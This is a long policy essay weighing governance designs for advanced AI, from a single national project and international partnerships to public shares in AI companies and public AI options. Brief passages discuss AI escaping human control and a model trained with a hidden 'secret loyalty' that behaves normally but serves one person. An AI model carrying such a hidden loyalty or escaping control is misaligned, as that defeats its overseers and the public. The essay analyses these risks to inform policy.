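A single project would have less reason to skip safety work, because no other American developer could overtake it. But teams inside the project might still compete, and the country would lose some benefits of rivalry, such as companies examining each other's models for faults. Hadshar and Davidson expect less racing overall, but perhaps not much less, because they think regulators could restrain several private companies too.

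Congress still hadn't limited the pace of AI development two years later, which casts some doubt on that last point. If federal rules never come, a single project would reduce racing by more than Hadshar and Davidson expected. They list this among the ways their conclusion could be wrong.

### Would the race with China slow down?

A country that pools its compute might progress faster and build a bigger lead. It could then slow down when its models became dangerous and still stay ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own compute.

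For example, suppose American developers are 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and China is seven months behind, the average gap Epoch AI has found. If pooling made the Americans 50% faster, they would arrive after 16 months. If China still took 31 months, the lead would grow from seven months to 15. But if China also became 50% faster, it would arrive after about 21 months, and the lead would shrink to less than five. In this example, the United States gains time for safety work only if China speeds up by less than about 35%.

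A single project might not be faster, because it could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might find it politically difficult to pause even with a comfortable lead.

Hadshar and Davidson are unsure of the overall effect, but their best guess is that the race would intensify. They would change their minds if China lacked the chips to respond, or if the American merger went surprisingly smoothly. A chip shortage is plausible because Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI compute, but so far this hasn't kept them far behind.

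### Would the models be harder to steal?

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. If several companies have similar models, a thief only needs to break into the least secure one. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government security experts.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels proposed by RAND, an American research institute. Companies below that level can't be relied on to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign states. Protection against states could require intrusive background checks, travel restrictions and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Companies are unlikely to impose these measures while their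 rivals don't, partly because the measures would slow research and drive staff away.

However, the government could require the same protection at every company, or help provide it. A single project would also be a more valuable target, so it might face stronger and earlier attacks. If it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies would have, spies would have more ways in. Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, got into the Manhattan Project even though it was a secret government programme.

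Hadshar and Davidson think model weights would be harder to steal from a single project, but that China would try harder to steal them. They therefore expect a single project to do more to keep models away from terrorists and poorer states than from China.

### Why they oppose a single project

Hadshar and Davidson object most strongly to the power a single project would have. It would have more resources than any of today's developers and no domestic rival with the expertise to expose its mistakes. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to use weaker ones. It would probably also work more closely with the president and the security agencies than several companies could.

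The increase in power would be smaller if one company was going to dominate anyway, or if the founders designed the project well. The founders could require the project to license its models to many companies and publish its risk assessments, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a later government could drop these rules. It would find it harder to remove the competitive pressure that makes private companies sell good models to keep their customers.

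They conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure of this, and say that nobody should be very confident of the opposite view either. They think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

They also reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, for example, two companies could split the market and both cover their costs. The government could meet its security needs by contracting with several companies, as it does with defence firms.

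### Fewer projects, fewer chances of disaster

A stronger argument for a single project is that each additional developer adds another chance of disaster. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes human control and causes irreversible harm. If four developers' failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). A single project would then be safer even if its risk were 15%, three times that of each private developer.

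However, AI companies often adopt similar methods, so one hidden flaw could affect all of them, and reducing their number would then help less. Having several companies might also make an escaped AI system easier to contain, if the others had safe systems that could stop it. But this offers little protection against harm that is fast and hard to defend against, such as the release of an engineered virus.

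A government could also limit the number of risky attempts without merging companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body might have to approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable AI. This would reduce the number of attempts only if the body refused some of them.

Their conclusion also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing unintended goals below 10%, and they hadn't modelled how to weigh it against the danger of dictatorship. The table uses invented numbers to show why this matters. It assumes that a single project cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth and raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%, and that both outcomes are equally bad.

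| Risk of losing control with several projects | The same risk with one project | Change in that risk | Change in the risk of dictatorship | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | −2 points | +3 points | +1 point |
| 15% | 12% | −3 points | +3 points | None |
| 30% | 24% | −6 points | +3 points | −3 points |

Someone who thinks disaster is likely could therefore accept most of Hadshar and Davidson's reasoning and still favour a single project. Dictators can use AI to stay in power only if it obeys them, so people who worry about who controls AI are assuming that someone does. A small group that seized power with AI could also increase the risk of losing control of it, because the group would have to trust it with much of the work of governing.

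All of this assumes that the project's leaders would use their freedom from competition to be careful. President Trump's dismissal of the danger is some reason to doubt that they would.

### How could a small group seize power?

People who attempt a coup normally need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Aschenbrenner relies on this protection when he argues that existing institutions can safely control very powerful AI. He mentions generals who refuse illegal orders.

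If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and programmers, the people controlling it would need far fewer helpers. Aschenbrenner warns that the head of a private AI company might be able to overthrow the government even without help from the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. But AI could also replace the people who might refuse a president's orders, which weakens the protection Aschenbrenner relies on.

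A single project would make it easier for its leaders to seize power. They could keep the most capable systems for themselves, leaving nobody else in the country with anything comparable to resist with. They could also train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally but served one person when it mattered. If the army and the ministries all used versions of that model, every version would have the same hidden loyalty. If there were several projects, rival developers would have the skill and motive to look for it.

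Competition protects people only while several developers have similarly capable models. A private company that gained a long lead would be almost as dangerous as a state monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson therefore suggest that the leader should have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in method. They also want outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its models, and better ways to prevent secret loyalties.

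Aschenbrenner thinks Congress should know about the project and the Senate should confirm its senior officials. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was so secret that even the vice president didn't know about it. Senators could reject an obviously unsuitable director, but they would struggle to detect a secret loyalty in a model they weren't allowed to examine.

### A project that only does pretraining

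Hadshar and Davidson outline a design that would limit a single project's power by having it carry out only pretraining and safety tests. Several private companies would then adapt the models and sell them. The outline doesn't settle who would own the project, pay for it or vote on its decisions.

Companies would no longer race to build the largest model, and customers would still have a choice of supplier. But the project would control the models every company depended on, so its leaders could favour some companies or withhold the best model. The later stages of training have also become more important since 2024, because reasoning models owe much of their ability to them. Companies could keep racing on those stages unless regulators covered them too.

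### Sharing a project between countries

Other designs limit the power of any one government by involving several. They differ most in how much say the United States would have.

| | US-led allied partnership | "Intelsat for AGI" | Partnership of middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, allied democracies and companies | Nine founding countries, including the United States, with others free to join | Mid-sized economies, without the United States or China |
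| Owners | Governments and companies, on terms they would negotiate | Countries and investors, with 52% for the United States | The member countries, on terms they would negotiate |
| Funding | Governments, technology companies and large investors | Members and companies, in return for shares | Members, through money, compute, data or staff |
| Decisions | The US government decides after consulting the others | Votes in proportion to shares, with two-thirds needed for major decisions | The founders would agree the voting rules |
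| Other developers | The project would eventually absorb them | They would need approval for very large training runs | They would carry on as before |

Belfield proposes the allied partnership and compares it to the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, and allies' levels of access depend on what they contribute. He notes that the programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

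He ranks an allied project above private and national ones for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and preventing misuse. He ranks a purely national project first only for security, and below private projects for peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and preventing misuse. Private projects come first only for feasibility.

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the one for misuse is hard to reconcile with the voting rules. He expects the US government to make the final decisions, while its allies could only object or leave. The allies would have real influence during construction, because the chip industry depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan. Once the model was running in American data centres, a threat to leave would matter much less.

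The partnership would start with a pilot and absorb the remaining private developers only if the pilot went well. It would therefore begin as one more developer and would not reduce racing until years later.

### An Intelsat for AI

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill set out a more detailed plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI.

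The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the treaty's rules would receive another 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies. The United States could win any ordinary vote alone and block any major decision, such as when to release a model. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need all the other founders to reach 67%, just over the two-thirds required for a major decision.

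Because shares owned by companies wouldn't carry votes, the United States might be able to make major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but his draft treaty leaves that rule out. The draft also doesn't list the start of a training run as a major decision, so the United States could order one by itself within an agreed safety policy.

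The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the project's compute would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. This would make it harder for one country to take a stored model, but a model must be decrypted to run, so whoever operated it would still have considerable power. MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse the shutdown switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

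His model is Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the US government in the early 1960s wanted to beat the Soviet Union in space, win support abroad and prevent the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. In 1962 Congress created a corporation called COMSAT to work with others on the system. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

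Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share ownership of an important technology, but weaker evidence that it would share control of a decisive military advantage. A country that lost a vote about satellites might have had to accept worse telephone service, while one that lost a vote about very powerful AI might fear for its independence.

MacAskill still tentatively favours an international project, but has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make it reliable. Either would weaken the case for giving one project a monopoly.

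### A partnership without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to form a partnership to build frontier models, mainly so they don't have to rely on American or Chinese ones. The June 2026 export order, which cut off customers in allied countries, supports their concern. Members would receive licences to use the models, either equally or according to their contributions. Appointed managers would run the partnership under the members' supervision, to avoid long negotiations over every decision.

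Researchers project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. The European Union had already committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, so one such cluster looks affordable for a group of countries. But the researchers warn that their estimates are unreliable. A developer also needs money for many experiments as well as the final run.

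They are also optimistic about staffing. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those other countries long ago, some of whom may not want to go back.

If successful, the partnership would add another competitor that could lose control of a powerful model. It could still improve safety if it invented more reliable methods that others copied, or if it attracted researchers away from careless companies.

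## What changes if the public owns shares in AI companies?

A government could own shares in AI companies that carry a right to dividends, voting rights, or both. Dividends would let it spread the gains from AI, and voting rights would give officials a say over safety.

The Trump administration has acquired both kinds in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9% stake. Intel's filing described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also holds a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto some company decisions.

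By early December 2026 the Trump administration had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The administration's priorities are chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy. Some stakes are warrants, or rights to buy shares later at a set price. For example, the Department of Energy let Lithium Americas postpone loan payments in exchange for warrants to buy 5% of the company.

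The Intel stake has been very profitable on paper. It was worth $36 billion in April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The government paid for it with funding it had already awarded to Intel, so it got shares for money it would otherwise have given away. But one rising share price is weak evidence about the other 40 stakes, and they have little oversight. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested 27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the current stakes have neither a special inspector general nor an oversight panel, both of which Congress created to watch the government's investments in the 2008 bank rescues.

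### Senator Sanders's bill

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half of every large AI company, to give the public both the money and the votes. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply this levy to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. Those receipts include income from data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the levy would cover chipmakers as well as developers.

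The companies would issue new shares to the Treasury. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that, to give the Treasury a 50% stake, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and hand them all over, rather than transfer 50 existing shares. This would halve everyone else's percentage. Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, would be down to about 25%.

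Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but a company would also have to give the public a matching share for every share it issued later, including those it gave its staff as pay. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, with half already in public hands, and it raises $100 billion by selling shares at a fair price. The company is now worth $300 billion, of which the new investors own $100 billion, the public owns $150 billion, and the older private shareholders own $50 billion, half of what they had before. Companies that need huge sums for compute would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

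Companies such as Google would also have to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. Google's AI researchers could then no longer rely on advertising profits to pay for their chips. Together, these rules would probably slow AI development, however the public shareholders voted.

A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the shares through a sovereign wealth fund. The president would appoint its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

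The commission would vote the shares and fill as many board seats as the shares entitled it to. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so.

Only one of the commission's seven seats is for an AI specialist. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes it as a seat for expertise in AI safety. But the bill would accept someone who had only developed or deployed AI systems, so the commission might have no safety expert.

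The bill had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Democrats have since won control of Congress for 2027, which may improve the idea's chances. Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

### How much would people receive?

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people.

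The valuation is less certain. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in November, below the $1.5 trillion it had sought, and some investors cut their estimates for Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to Arab 48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس"* (2026). The table shows the dividend at lower valuations.

| What the fund holds | Value of the fund | 5% a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
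| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| The same shares after a fall of a quarter | $5.25 trillion | $263 billion | $770 |
| The same shares after a fall of half | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic only | $1.4 trillion | $69 billion | $200 |

As the last row shows, OpenAI and Anthropic would supply only about a fifth of the $7 trillion. The rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses of companies like Google. The levy could also lower the value of the shares it collected, because investors pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit.

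Finding the cash is a bigger problem, because the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. For the fund to receive $350 billion a year on half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends. OpenAI is losing about $11 billion a quarter. Profitable chipmakers could pay some dividends, but the first payouts would probably be far below $1,000.

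Sanders points to Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil money. That dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, so even an established fund doesn't provide a steady income. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

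Sanders would reply that AI was also built on a public resource, the accumulated knowledge of humanity. If so, it is hard to see why only Americans should receive the dividend, since people in Kenya and Brazil wrote some of the training material too.

### OpenAI's plan and Trump's

OpenAI proposed a smaller version of the idea in April 2026. Its "Public Wealth Fund" would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI, and the company might donate shares to start it, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. In July, newspapers reported that Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that he suggested other leading developers do the same.

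At the November valuations, 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $138 billion. A 5% yearly payout from that would come to about $20 per person. This is a tenth of what Sanders's levy would raise from the same two companies, and it would hardly help someone who had lost a job to AI.

Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions other possible motives, such as pleasing President Trump or winning government contracts. Sanders thinks the plan doesn't go far enough, because he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

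Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Amodei has suggested paying for income support through taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax, which would raise money without making the government a shareholder.

Trump has supported public stakes since at least June 2026, when he said an arrangement with AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Officials had held early talks with developers about giving up shares voluntarily, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that ideas included putting the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children, or into a sovereign wealth fund. Trump ordered plans for such a fund in February 2025, but DeHaven points out that it still doesn't exist and that a president can't create one by executive order.

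The government had published no details of a stake in AI developers by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Trump's more recent remarks concern Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Asked on 23 November about taking a stake, he said "I would have loved it, but I don't want to get sued", but the next day he said it was "probably not too late". On 1 December White House officials told the news site Semafor that people should take the idea seriously, although Trump hadn't yet raised it with the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*.

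### Could public votes make AI safer?

A passive stake like the one in Intel would not directly improve safety. Sanders's commission could do more, but it would have less power over a particular release than he suggests. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one. And managers, supervised by the board, normally decide whether to release a model, with no shareholder vote.

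Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposes giving the government equal representation on each company's board. A proposal usually fails if the vote is tied, so if a company's rules required the board to approve each major release, the public directors could stop one by voting against it. If managers could release models without board approval, the public directors would need a majority to stop them, which they wouldn't have. A law requiring board approval would let the public directors block releases in that case too.

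The public directors would at least see internal test results and hear about accidents early. Public ownership could also weaken the pressure to race. A company's private owners lose money when a rival overtakes it, but a fund that owns half of each company loses on one and gains on the other. *Racing to the precipice* models an AI race and finds that companies take fewer risks when they mind losing less.

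The commission might not be able to use this advantage, however, because the bill forbids it from coordinating the competitive conduct of rival companies. If its directors got OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models by the same 90 days, they might break that rule. American Action Forum, by contrast, doubts that anyone could enforce the rule when directors with identical goals sit on every board, and it notes that competition law generally stops one person from being a director of two competitors. Congress could add an exception to the bill for safety delays approved by an outside body.

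Public safety is also only one of the commission's five goals. Sanders told reporters that its members could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. A commission that used most of its influence to protect jobs might slow the sale of useful products without making the most dangerous research safer.

If safety is the main goal, a golden share might work better than owning half the stock. A public body could hold a veto over major releases but have no right to profit, much as Anthropic's trust has votes but no financial stake. The public would forgo dividends, but the body would have no financial reason to approve a risky release. The body would still need protection from the president, who could otherwise use the veto for unrelated political ends.

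### When the regulator owns shares

Critics argue that a government can't regulate companies fairly while it profits from them. DeHaven, speaking to CBS News, compared such a government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". The government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and could use any of these roles to help the ones it holds shares in. American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out newcomers.

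Owning shares would also give officials a reason to regulate lightly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so the government would gain by helping the company grow. A strict testing rule that delayed the company's products would cost the government money.

The government already has an interest in high profits because it taxes them. At the federal rate of 21%, it takes $21 of every $100 of profit a company earns. If it also owned 5% of the shares, it would have a claim on about $4 of the remaining $79, for a total of about $25. If it owned half the shares, as under Sanders's levy, the total would be about $60. So the 5% plan would add little to the government's interest in high profits, while Sanders's levy would nearly triple it.

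Taxes apply to every company, though, while a government that owns shares in only some companies has a reason to favour those. Suppose the government had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic in June 2026, when its export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order would have helped OpenAI, and even if officials had acted only for security reasons, few people at Anthropic would have believed them. Altman's suggestion that all the leading developers contribute the same percentage would reduce this problem, as would Sanders's levy, but smaller competitors would still be outside the fund.

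The conflict could affect national security if the government owned part of Nvidia. The government restricts which chips the company may sell to China, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) warns that a stake would complicate those decisions. The government already has a version of this conflict because, since January 2026, licences for some AI chip sales to China have required that part of the proceeds go to the US Treasury.

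Keeping the shares in a fund separate from the regulator, as Kalash proposes, is a partial remedy. But Congress would still write the safety laws, and voters would still receive the cheques. If a strict new law cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Under the 5% plan, the same 10% fall would cost each person about $2. A small stake is politically safer because hardly anyone would notice the loss.

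Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the critics overlook democracy. For them, the central question is whether the public will have any real say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They criticise Trump for making his deals with little public discussion, but they don't think this discredits public shareholding itself. Many countries have it, and they cite Volkswagen and Renault as companies partly owned by public bodies.

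Volkswagen shows that having a public shareholder doesn't always make a company careful. The German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the votes and had seats on the supervisory board while the company was cheating on diesel emissions tests. The state also wanted to protect local jobs, and its directors either didn't know about the cheating or didn't stop it.

Public stakes can also lead to stricter regulation. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that Trump's stakes in the AI supply chain could be "an important point of leverage" for a future president who wanted to regulate the industry. The Cato Institute quotes him as a warning, because former Biden officials have also suggested using the precedent to pressure gun and oil companies. Each government could use the leverage for its own aims, so it is a less reliable way to improve safety than a law that binds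 every government until Congress changes it.

### Competition would shrink the dividend

A public fund would be worth most if AI companies made very large profits, but competition holds profits down. Suppose a company with no rivals sells 100 million subscriptions at $50 each, and each costs $10 to provide. It makes $4 billion, and a public fund with half the shares has a claim on $2 billion. Rivals then enter and push the price down to $15. If the number of subscriptions and the cost stay the same, total profit falls to $500 million and the public's half to $250 million.

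In this example, competition costs the fund $1.75 billion but saves customers $3.5 billion, so the public as a whole is better off. But heavy users of AI save the most, while someone who never uses it only loses part of a dividend. Officials would also see the fund's loss in their accounts much more easily than the savings spread among customers, which could tempt them to protect the companies from new competitors.

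*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) found the same tension in a computer model of an automated economy. In the model, AI owners collect a rent, meaning profit above what a competitive market would allow, from everyone who needs their technology. A levy captures this rent for the public, but competition eliminates it. The rent is about an eighth of the economy's output in the main version, and grows to about a quarter if automation makes AI more essential and its owners can charge more.

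Those sizes follow from Wossnig's assumptions, and the model concerns taxes in a country like Britain, which imports its AI, so it can't predict what an American fund would earn. It does show how a foreign customer would lose out, since Britain would pay the rent to American companies and Sanders's fund would share half of it among Americans. British governments could recover some of the rent by taxing AI revenue earned in Britain, or encourage competition so that their citizens pay lower prices.

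Sanders's commission would face the same choice, because it would have to promote fair competition while managing a fund that depends on high profits. If new companies kept driving down the price of AI, the commission would be meeting its competition goal, but the yearly payments would shrink.

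## What would a public option for AI do?

With a public option, the government would offer its own AI service and leave AI companies in private hands. People would benefit through lower prices and wider access, so competition would help them, whereas it would shrink a dividend from company stock. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, says in Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026) that public AI is less about taking revenue from the big companies than about making sure they "aren't the only players in town". Nathan Sanders, a researcher affiliated with Harvard, and Bruce Schneier also think there are better ways to reach Senator Bernie Sanders' goals than taking company stock (*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, 2026).

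### Where the idea comes from

Public options are common outside AI. The US Postal Service competes with UPS and FedEx, and public universities compete with private ones. The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott wrote about such services in their 2019 book, *The Public Option*.

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for publicly controlled AI, credits that essay with coining the phrase "public AI". *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposes a more specific plan, in which a new federal agency, the Centers for AI Services, would build general-purpose models and offer them to everyone in the United States at a reasonable price.

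In September 2024, Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the US government shouldn't depend on a few technology companies for its defence.

In March 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed a public model for Canada, which is spending $2 billion over five years on AI computing. Despite its title, Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* proposes building a new model, whereas their later plan was to take over two existing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

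The journalist Ezra Klein brought the idea to a wider audience on 31 May 2026 with a New York Times column, *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*. In the version reprinted by The San Juan Daily Star, he suggested there should perhaps be "at least one frontier-level model" under public control. He thought a model alone wouldn't be enough. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was possible only because the US government had helped pay for a database of protein structures since the 1970s. The rest of his agenda in the table below comes from an AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), so its details are less certain.

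| Proposal | Data | Compute | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI agency (March 2024) | Public-domain works, licensed content and data people agree to share | Public, with help from private contractors | Public general-purpose models, the core of the plan | Basic chatbots and image generators, with specialised products left to companies |
| Public AI Network (August 2024) | Public datasets | Public computing clusters | Public models | Services free or at cost |
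| Sitaraman and Pascal's plan (September 2024) | Government data prepared for training | Public data centres and cloud computing | Public models for security and other public purposes | Possibly for government use only |
| Canadian proposal (March 2026) | Not specified | Paid for from the existing $2 billion programme | An open national model | Uses in health care, schools and other services |
| Klein's column (May 2026) | New public datasets | Subsidised access for universities and public agencies | At least one frontier-level model | Help with using government services |

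None of these plans would have the government make its own chips. Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, describes Sitaraman and Pascal's plan as covering everything from silicon to applications, but the plan's list of public investments starts with data centres.

### How would a public model limit private prices?

Suppose everyone values a private model at 10, and the company that makes it charges 10 because it has no competitors. The government then offers a public model at cost, which is 3. Users value the public model at 6, so buying it leaves them 3 better off. To keep its customers, the company must leave them at least as well off, so it can charge at most 7.

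Highest private price = public price + gap in value

If the gap grows to 8, the limit rises to 11, so a company charging 10 doesn't have to lower its price. The public model is worth only 2 to users and costs 3, so nobody would buy it. The government could put some pressure on the company's price by giving the public model away, which would lower the limit to 8, but taxpayers would then pay the model's whole cost.

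A public model could lower prices without having many users. If the company cut its price from 10 to 7 in response, its customers might all stay, and each would save 3. The number of people using the public model would therefore be a poor measure of its success. But with few users to share the cost of training, the model might need a subsidy even if the government charged 3 for it.

People also use AI differently. Suppose 50 people mainly write emails and value the public model at only 2 less than the private one, while another 50 write complex software and value it at 8 less. If each customer costs the company 1 to serve, it could keep everyone by charging 5, for a profit of 400, or keep only the programmers by charging 10, for a profit of 450. It would charge 10. The email writers would switch to the public model and each be 5 better off, but the programmers would save nothing.

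Private competition may already lower prices more than a public model could. If rivals have pushed the price down to 6, a public model that caps it at 7 doesn't lower it further. Several companies now sell access to open-weight models, and OpenAI is losing money at its current prices, so customers probably don't need government help to get a low price for now.

People might need a public AI model later if only a few companies survive. Sanders and colleagues point to Uber and Lyft, which used investors' money to undercut their competitors for about a decade and then raised fares. A public model could limit a similar price increase in AI, but only if the government had already built it. Taxpayers would therefore have to fund the model before knowing whether they would need it.

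The government also buys AI, and Sitaraman and Pascal expect it to get better offers from contractors if it can do the work itself. A contractor that knows an agency has no alternative can charge more and deliver late. The government could get these better offers even if the public never used its model.

### Guaranteed access

Sanders and colleagues compare a public model to roads and the postal service, which serve everyone. The Public AI Network argues that some AI tools will be so important for taking part in public life that everyone should have them free or at cost.

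Each answer from a model uses computing time, so a free public service could run out of capacity. A private company can raise its price or limit use. A public agency would need to decide whether to serve a hospital before a student or have everyone wait in the same queue. Sanders and colleagues want the public to have a say in those rules.

Guaranteed access can also mean that a foreign government can't cut users off. The Canadian proposal warned about relying on companies that must obey US law. When the US export order took two of Anthropic's models offline three months later, a Canadian model on Canadian computers would have kept running. An American public model wouldn't have protected Canadians this way, because the US government could have restricted it too.

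### A standard of openness

A public developer could publish its training data, methods and finished model. Sanders and colleagues also want it to avoid copying from the web without permission, and to give the people who help train the model jobs covered by US labour law. If it produced a useful model this way, private companies would find it harder to claim that doing so is impossible.

Companies wouldn't have to follow the public developer's example, and most customers may care more about the quality of a model's answers than about its training data. The Public AI Network therefore suggests that governments could require companies to adopt some of the public developer's practices. A working public model would help regulators judge what such a rule would cost.

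Publishing a powerful model also carries risks, because nobody can recall it if people find a dangerous use. Sitaraman and Pascal leave the debate about open models aside, but the risk depends on how advanced the public model is. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so publishing a model a year behind would add little to what people can already download. Publishing the world's most capable model would be much riskier, because people can't already download anything as capable.

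### Expertise inside government

Officials who had built a model themselves would be better at judging what companies tell them. Sitaraman and Pascal blame years of outsourcing for weakening the government's technical skills, and mention the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act's health insurance website. They want agencies to hire their own AI staff, who could build systems and check contractors' work.

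A public option would most clearly improve safety by giving officials experience in training and testing models. They would then know better where to look for faults when companies submitted new models to the government's voluntary testing scheme. They could learn much of this from a model well behind the frontier.

Some safety research needs the newest models, because certain faults appear only in more capable systems. Sitaraman and Pascal therefore want the government to be able to build its own frontier models. Lockwood calls that unworkable and says the government should cooperate with the companies instead. A law giving public researchers access to private models would be much cheaper, though companies would resist sharing trade secrets.

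### Should a public model follow the frontier or lead it?

Under the Canadian proposal, public AI would trail the leading private models. The proposal cites Apertus, Switzerland's public model, as its example, estimates that it is a year or two behind, and argues that this is good enough for most uses. It explicitly rejects pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

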